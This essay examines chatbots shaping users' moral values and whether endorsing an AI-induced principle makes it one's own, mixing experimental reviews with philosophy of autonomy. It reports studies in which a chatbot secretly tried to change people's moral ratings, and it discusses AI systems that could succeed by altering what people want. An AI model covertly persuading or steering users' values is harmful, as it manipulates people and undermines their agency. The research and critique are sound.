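*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is probably the most careful recent study of AI-assisted reflection. In it, 200 Americans wrote advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. After each one, they filled in a questionnaire about their values. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help them reason without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the same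 considerations.

Compared with the fixed text, the conversations shifted people's values towards their own interests and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference had almost vanished by the third dilemma, where nobody used AI. If the researchers had stopped after the second, they wouldn't have seen how quickly the effect faded.

They also compared each person's advice with that person's own conversation and with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words and ideas with the person's own conversation. This is a good way to detect what people take from a chatbot, and it resembles comparing a person's own principle with a stranger's. But it measures what people wrote, not whether they would have accepted the ideas in the other conversation.

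People spent about four minutes longer on the task in the conversations than with the fixed text, so the extra time may explain some of the shift. The three models had similar effects, but they all had the same instructions, and the study could easily have missed a modest difference between them. A chatbot may affect people's values even when it recommends nothing, so if one collects the verdicts in a test of induced principles, the no-principle group should talk to it too.

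*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* comes closest to comparing two extractors. Its longer experiment randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with the deontological or the utilitarian model. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Spontaneous changes can't easily explain these differences, because both groups judged the same dilemmas at the same times and had similar inclinations beforehand.

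The researchers may be right to conclude that people had internalised the models' arguments, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and some might just have remembered their last answers. In a second experiment with 274 people, the researchers also asked about 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination. They estimated that the deontological model, by strengthening deontological inclinations, made people less willing to vote for each of them. This is some evidence that the effect extends to new cases, although the estimate depends partly on the correlation between people's inclinations and their policy views.

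*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared persuasion with neutral conversation in the same 53 people. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For four of the acts, they then talked with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and for another four, with one that talked about something else.

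| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, which creates the same problem as the fluke verdicts about the gift. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people answer again, even without persuasion. The last row of the table combines high and low ratings, so upward and downward shifts could cancel out and make the ratings look steadier than they were. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. Splitting the neutral conversations by first rating in the same way would have made the main comparison more convincing.

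They also say that the effect grew over the two weeks. Their index of persuasion rose from 0.087 to 0.158, but the same index for neutral conversations rose from −0.020 to 0.030. The gap between the two grew only from 0.107 to 0.128, so most of the apparent growth may have had nothing to do with persuasion. And because the neutral chatbot didn't discuss the acts, the experiment can't separate the effect of the persuasive chatbot's arguments from that of thinking about the act for longer.

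Other studies have used more closely matched comparisons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* had one group exposed to AI, one to AI with reasoning, one to other people, and a control group. This kind of comparison can show whether people are responding to AI in particular or would go along with anyone. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people talked either to a modern AI or to one limited to the world of 1930. The 1930 version weakened their belief that morals had declined over the past century by 0.80 points more than the modern one did, and people who used it reported 0.41 standard deviations more insight. Since both groups talked to an AI, the conversation alone can't explain the difference. But people could feel that they had gained insight even if they had only been persuaded.

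The table compares the three experiments that measured changes over time with the proposed design.

| | Rahman and colleagues | *Morally Programmed LLMs*, longer experiment | Teng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle induced from the person's verdicts | No | No | No |
| Comparison with a stranger's material | Yes, for the text of the advice | No | No |
| Comparison for spontaneous change | Fixed AI text | The other model's group | Neutral conversations |
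| AI systems with different moral leanings | No, three models with the same instructions | Yes | No, one chatbot that argued in both directions |
| Last measurement | Next task, same session | Two weeks | About two weeks |
| Judgments measured again after disclosure | No | No | No |

The easiest improvement would be to tell participants exactly how the researchers had instructed the chatbot, and then ask for one more set of judgments. They could have done this in the two experiments whose effects lasted two weeks.

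## Philosophical arguments about informed endorsement

Someone who still accepts the serious-harm principle once they know its implications, its origin and the alternatives has given an informed endorsement, and that seems a good reason to call the principle theirs. How good depends on which of these claims we have in mind:

- Endorsement is evidence of a value. People accept a principle because they already held it, or something close to it.
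- Endorsement makes a value the person's own, whatever they held before.
- Endorsement gives permission. The person, or someone acting for them, may now act on the principle.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who gives up meat after hearing a good argument has made a new principle their own, but their acceptance isn't evidence that they held it last year. A landlord may sincerely endorse a rule of letting flats only to members of his own church, which makes the rule his own but doesn't make it permissible to follow. The experiments on decoys and false feedback bear mainly on whether endorsing a principle is evidence that someone already held it, while many philosophers who defend endorsement care more about whether it makes the principle their own.

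### Why endorsement might be enough

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes two addicts who crave the same drug and always give in. One hates his addiction and wants to be moved by his desire to stop. Frankfurt calls this want a second-order volition. The addict identifies with his desire to stop by forming this volition, which makes that desire "more truly his own" and lets him reasonably describe the craving as a force that isn't his. The other addict doesn't care which desire moves him. Frankfurt also imagines a willing addict, who is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. He can't help wanting the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely, because he has made the desire his own.

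Someone who praised an ugly scarf may have wanted both to spare a friend's feelings and to be honest. If they accept the serious-harm principle and want to live by it, they side with honesty. On Frankfurt's view, that choice could be their own even though an extractor led them to it, since he sees no contradiction in a person having the will they want and someone else being responsible for it.

Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without considering what is at stake. In later essays he asked for "wholehearted" identification, which P. S. Greenspan explains as having resolved any conflict among one's higher-level desires. A hesitant "yes" to a principle wouldn't meet that standard.

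Christine Korsgaard gives endorsement a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 Tanner Lectures. People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is a reason to act, and once they have asked, they can't go ahead without an answer. A reason, she argues, is an impulse that survives this scrutiny. Whether it survives depends on the person's practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as a friend, a doctor or a human being. A doctor might find that she couldn't lie to a dying patient and still think of herself as a doctor. The principle against lying to patients then has authority over her, and that authority comes from her own mind.

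One of Korsgaard's examples suggests that it isn't enough to accept a general principle once. A lawyer whose rich client left his money to medical research finds a later will that leaves it to a worthless nephew. She would disapprove of herself for suppressing the will. But she believes her disapproval exists only because such acts usually do harm, and this one would do good, so she stops treating it as a reason. Korsgaard concludes that people have to endorse the particular motives they act on, not just their general moral dispositions. Someone who accepted the serious-harm principle last month must still ask whether it gives them a reason to tell the truth now, when a neighbour wants to know why they were at the hospital.

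Ideal-advisor views hold that what is good for a person depends on what a better-informed version of that person would endorse. In Peter Railton's essay on moral realism, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons perfectly. On Railton's view, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is plenty of clear fluids.

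On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, not the advisor's approval. The advisor's wish reflects those facts. So even a perfect endorsement is only evidence, and it is evidence of what benefits a person, not of what is morally right.

Other philosophers have extended the idea beyond a person's own good. David Lewis's paper *Dispositional theories of value* (1989) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. In the same symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith proposes that an act is morally right if the agent would want to do it after deliberating according to valid principles of reason, and he expects every rational creature who deliberated that way to share the desire. Someone who has read a page about how an extractor works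 is far from any of these ideals, but closer than someone who has read only the principle.

These views all start from the individual, whereas Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, starts from the variety of people's moral beliefs. He argues that theorists should look for fair principles for AI that people can reflectively endorse despite their moral disagreements, and that they don't have to identify the true moral principles. On this view, endorsement works as a kind of permission only if the principles are also fair. For example, if everyone in a town accepted a principle that let a chatbot lie to visitors, the visitors would still have grounds to complain.

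### Endorsement shaped by circumstances

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster used the story to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty. She described women in rural India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but felt no anger about it until a government programme told them their situation was unjust. Before that, they might sincerely have endorsed a principle under which they were owed nothing more.

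Something similar could happen with the lie to the dying patient. Suppose a woman's relatives have always hidden bad news from her, and she has come to think that patients are better off not knowing. An extractor offers her "Lying is permissible when it spares someone distress", and she accepts it, fully understanding what it implies. Her acceptance is good evidence of what she believes, and it would be odd to deny that the belief is hers. But her acceptance would be a poor excuse for lying to her about her illness, because she has never had the chance to find out whether she prefers the truth.

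Defenders of endorsement can reply that everyone's values adapt to circumstances and that giving up a hopeless ambition is often wise. Elster himself distinguished adapting without noticing from deliberately reshaping one's own desires. If we set aside the woman's view because of its history, we have to replace it with someone else's judgment. Railton expects people to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal, but he warns that cultures can instil wants that go against those interests.

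Nussbaum answered by listing things that every society owes its members, whatever they have learned to accept. This protects people against adaptation but gives up the idea that endorsement is decisive. Elster suggested the less drastic check of seeing whether the preference changes when the missing option becomes available. For the woman in the example, that would mean offering her the truth about her own test results. Telling her that other people would want to know theirs probably wouldn't be enough.

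### Endorsement that somebody implanted

Alfred Mele described two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she came to value it through her own choices. Beth has other interests. Her dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values while she sleeps. Beth wakes up, reflects, and wholeheartedly endorses her new life. Her state of mind now matches Ann's in every respect that matters to Frankfurt, but most people would hesitate to call the values Beth's own.

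Frankfurt's defenders can accept the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* entry calls views like his coherentist, because they require only that a person's motives fit their own point of view, whatever its origin or content. One reason to accept this is that our values are shaped by things we didn't choose, such as our parents and first language. If outside causes were enough to disqualify a value, we would have very few left. Some philosophers do go that far. The entry describes incompatibilist views, which hold that nobody governs themselves if events beyond their control fully determine what they do.

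John Christman's historical account lies between these positions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also have been able to reflect on it properly. Beth fails this test because she would have fought the dean's plan. Most people who learned to value honesty from their parents pass it.

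Christman's condition is easy to apply to extractors, because disclosure gives people the chance to object. Someone who learns that an extractor wrote the serious-harm principle from their eight verdicts, and that its designers preferred plain terms, may have no complaint. They would have very good reason to object if the extractor had misreported the gift verdict to make the principle seem to fit.

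But Beth may be grateful to the dean after the brainwashing. Her gratitude comes from the values he implanted, so it can't show that the process was acceptable. Someone who approves of an extractor should therefore be able to judge it by values that it hasn't changed. This is realistic after one cycle, because a single principle about lying leaves most of a person's outlook unchanged. After ten cycles covering honesty, loyalty and fairness, they may be judging the extractor by values it helped shape.

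### Whether full information gives one answer

J. David Velleman objected that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they are presented. Someone deciding whether doctors may hide a fatal diagnosis could read a survey of what patients want or watch a film of one patient hearing the news, and both could be accurate. If the survey leads them to one principle and the film to another, there is no single answer to what they would accept if they knew the facts.

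The best reply is to accept part of this objection. Some presentations leave out or exaggerate something important, and we can exclude those. A view that a person holds after seeing any of several remaining presentations is more plausibly informed than one that depends on a single presentation. Where the remaining presentations still lead to different answers, the person has no settled informed view on that point, and defenders of an advisor theory should admit this.

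David Sobel objects that an ideal advisor would have to know what each life is like from the inside to say which is best for you, but some lives depend on ignorance of the others. His example is an Amish life, which is different for someone who has never known the alternatives. An advisor who remembers living in a modern city can't have that experience. This is much less of a problem when choosing between two principles about lying, since a person can consider most of what matters without living another life.

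Connie Rosati made two objections, which Kurt Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that people may not care what their advisor thinks. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. To understand the discomfort this causes, the advisor has to empathise with the friends. A person who lacks that empathy may not care about the advisor's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order what a chocolate-loving version of themselves would choose.

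Rosati also objects that the advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of cheerful insensitivity, the advisor would have to appreciate both fully, but normally each can be appreciated only by a different sort of person. An advisor who could become both sorts might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that these objections affect only theories that require people to know everything about their options. They do not affect a theory that asks what someone would want if they knew all they are capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. Gerald Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting people's ideals as part of what motivates them. If the tactless person wishes they were kinder, they already have a reason of their own to listen to a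 more empathetic advisor. This answer does not cover someone who has no such wish.

*On the limits of idealized values* points out that there are many ways to idealise a person, so someone who wants to know what their ideal self would value must first decide which ideal self to consult. The essay also warns people against passively waiting to discover what they would value instead of deciding what to value.

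Someone might also wonder why endorsement needs to be informed. David Enoch pointed out that it makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, if endorsement is evidence of a value, we have good reason to make sure the person is well informed, but if accepting a principle is what makes it theirs, it isn't obvious why they should have to learn anything first.

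I think defenders of ownership can answer this, at least for a principle's implications. Someone who doesn't realise that the serious-harm principle condemns their white lie hasn't accepted that condemnation. The *Personal Autonomy* entry makes a similar point about action, that a person who authorises one thing because they mistake it for another hasn't authorised what they do. Frankfurt's account doesn't require people to know how the extractor works, but Christman's does, because people can't object to a process they don't know about.

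### People who act on values they would reject in words

Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, so he decides to turn Jim in. When two men hunting runaways ask who is on the raft, he finds he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he scolds himself for being too weak to do right.

An extractor given Huck Finn's verdicts might have produced the principle "It is wrong to help take what belongs to someone else", and Huck would have endorsed it, knowing that it condemns his helping Jim escape. Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit for protecting Jim, because his weeks on the raft have led him to see Jim as a person like himself, and he responds to that even though he never puts it into words. On her reading, Huck acts on a value that he would reject if anyone stated it.

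Frankfurt noticed that some people are moved "by kindness when they intend to be nasty". On his early account, though, such a person violates their own higher-order volitions. That would make Huck's kindness less truly his than the prejudice he learned as a child, which seems backwards.

A defender could reply that endorsement can be implicit. Later in the novel, Huck tears up a letter that would have given Jim away and accepts that he will go to hell for it, which looks like taking a side. This reply may well work for the theory, but it doesn't work for the procedure, because Huck still wouldn't say "yes" to a written principle about Jim's rights. Railton's Lonnie is a more everyday case. He happens to drink some lemon-lime soda, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, without ever learning why they help.

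So explicit endorsement isn't necessary for a value to be someone's own. Huck's case also shows a weakness of inducing principles from verdicts alone. His verdicts come from the same upbringing as the principle he would accept, so they would fit it well, and only his behaviour would reveal the conflict.

### Two people and two extractors

Suppose Priya and Sam give the same eight verdicts about lying. One extractor offers Priya the serious-harm principle, and another offers Sam the right-to-know principle. Each learns what their principle implies, how the extractor works and what the other extractor wrote, and each keeps the principle they saw first. Priya now condemns the white lie about the gift and the lie to the neighbour about the hospital, while Sam excuses both.

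If Priya would have accepted Sam's principle had she seen it first, and Sam would have accepted hers, their endorsements are no evidence that they already disagreed about the hospital lie. They are better evidence that both accept what the principles have in common, such as the wrongness of lying for gain. If Priya and Sam had differed all along in some way that eight verdicts didn't reveal, swapping the extractors shouldn't have swapped their answers.

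Ownership is easier to defend. Two people can have different values, and Frankfurt would readily count each person's principle as their own. Christman could agree, provided that neither person objects to how they came by their principle. Korsgaard's account also allows the difference at first, because on her account what counts as a reason depends on how people think of themselves. She admits that this leaves "an element of relativism", and she needs a further argument to show that everyone has obligations to humanity as such.

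Smith compares a citizen of Leningrad who loves Leningrad with a Berliner who loves Berlin. Their upbringing explains the difference, neither has made a mistake, and it would be absurd for one to disapprove of the other. Smith thinks people would be right to panic if their concern for justice turned out to be like this, something "to be explained rather than justified". If Priya can explain her disagreement with Sam only by saying that she got a different extractor, her disapproval of the hospital lie starts to look like the Berliner's love of Berlin.

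On Smith's account, Priya and Sam can't both be right about that lie, because rightness depends on what all rational people would want. He accepts that rational people may not all want the same thing, in which case we would have to conclude that claims about rightness are false or revise our idea of what rightness is. Lewis's theory is more tolerant of differences. He says it doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but "it comes too close for comfort".

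Priya could point out that nearly all convictions depend on accidents. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who trained at Oxford, accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. He noticed that people trained at Oxford tended to accept it and people trained at Harvard tended to reject it, and he suspected that he would have rejected it had he studied at Harvard. If depending on such an accident were enough to discredit a belief, much of philosophy would be discredited too.

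Priya can't repeat her education, but she can compare the two principles and ask what supports each one, which Cohen couldn't easily do. She might decide that compliments are worthless if people give them regardless of what they think. That is a reason to condemn the white lie that doesn't involve the extractor. If she can't find a similar reason to condemn the hospital lie, she should hold that verdict tentatively.

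Each endorsement can therefore have authority over how the person who made it lives, so Priya may decide never to tell white lies and Sam may go on telling them. But neither endorsement gives Priya or Sam authority over the other, or settles whether the woman at the hospital did wrong.

### Stricter conditions

Designers could ask for more than an informed "yes". The table compares four conditions they might add.

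| Condition | What it contributes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| People see rival principles before they choose | No principle has the advantage of coming first | Someone still selects the rivals |
| The designers disclose the process | People can object to how they got the principle | People may approve because the process changed their values |
| People endorse the same principle whichever extractor they use | Better evidence that the principle reflects the person | Extractors may share a bias, and people can adopt new values |
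| People can withdraw their endorsement | Permission stays under their control | It is no evidence of what they valued before |

Informed endorsement already requires people to know about the alternatives, but Priya and Sam learned about theirs after starting with one principle. Showing people both principles at once would help with evidence and ownership, because they would choose for reasons they had compared.

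Stability across extractors is the best of the four as a test of evidence, but it is too strict for judging ownership. Someone who adopts a principle after hearing a new argument may have made it their own even though only one extractor would have suggested it. Designers could avoid an all-or-nothing answer by checking each implied verdict separately. Priya and Sam would agree about the lies for gain whichever extractor they used, and the hospital lie would remain unresolved.

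The freedom to withdraw matters most when someone else will act on the principle. Permission to act on it works more like consent, which people normally expect to be able to take back, whereas a coherentist can say that a value is yours even if you could never give it up. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a common view that consent is valid only if it is free of manipulation. People can only withdraw consent if they remember what they agreed to, so an assistant that applies Priya's principle should tell her when it does.

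### Endorsed principles as targets for AI

Some recent work questions whether developers should align AI with what people say they want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people also construct preferences through their interactions with AI. A system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could therefore succeed by changing what people want, and the measure wouldn't distinguish this from respecting their agency. An extractor judged only by its acceptance rate has the same problem.

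Principles may not be a better target, even though they are closer to people's reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences, especially when they care about values they can't easily compare. They warn about AI systems that steer people who have not yet formed a preference into the careers the systems rank highest. The extractors may have similarly steered Priya and Sam, whose eight verdicts left the hospital lie undecided.

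Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A later paper by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, cited in *Positive Alignment* (2026), similarly presents alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". For a hospital's chatbot, Priya's and Sam's endorsements would be two contributions to a discussion that also included nurses, patients and their families. Moral Graph Elicitation could help gather these contributions. If people's answers about the neighbour depended on which extractor they had used, the group would have to argue about that case directly rather than treat either answer as the public's decision.
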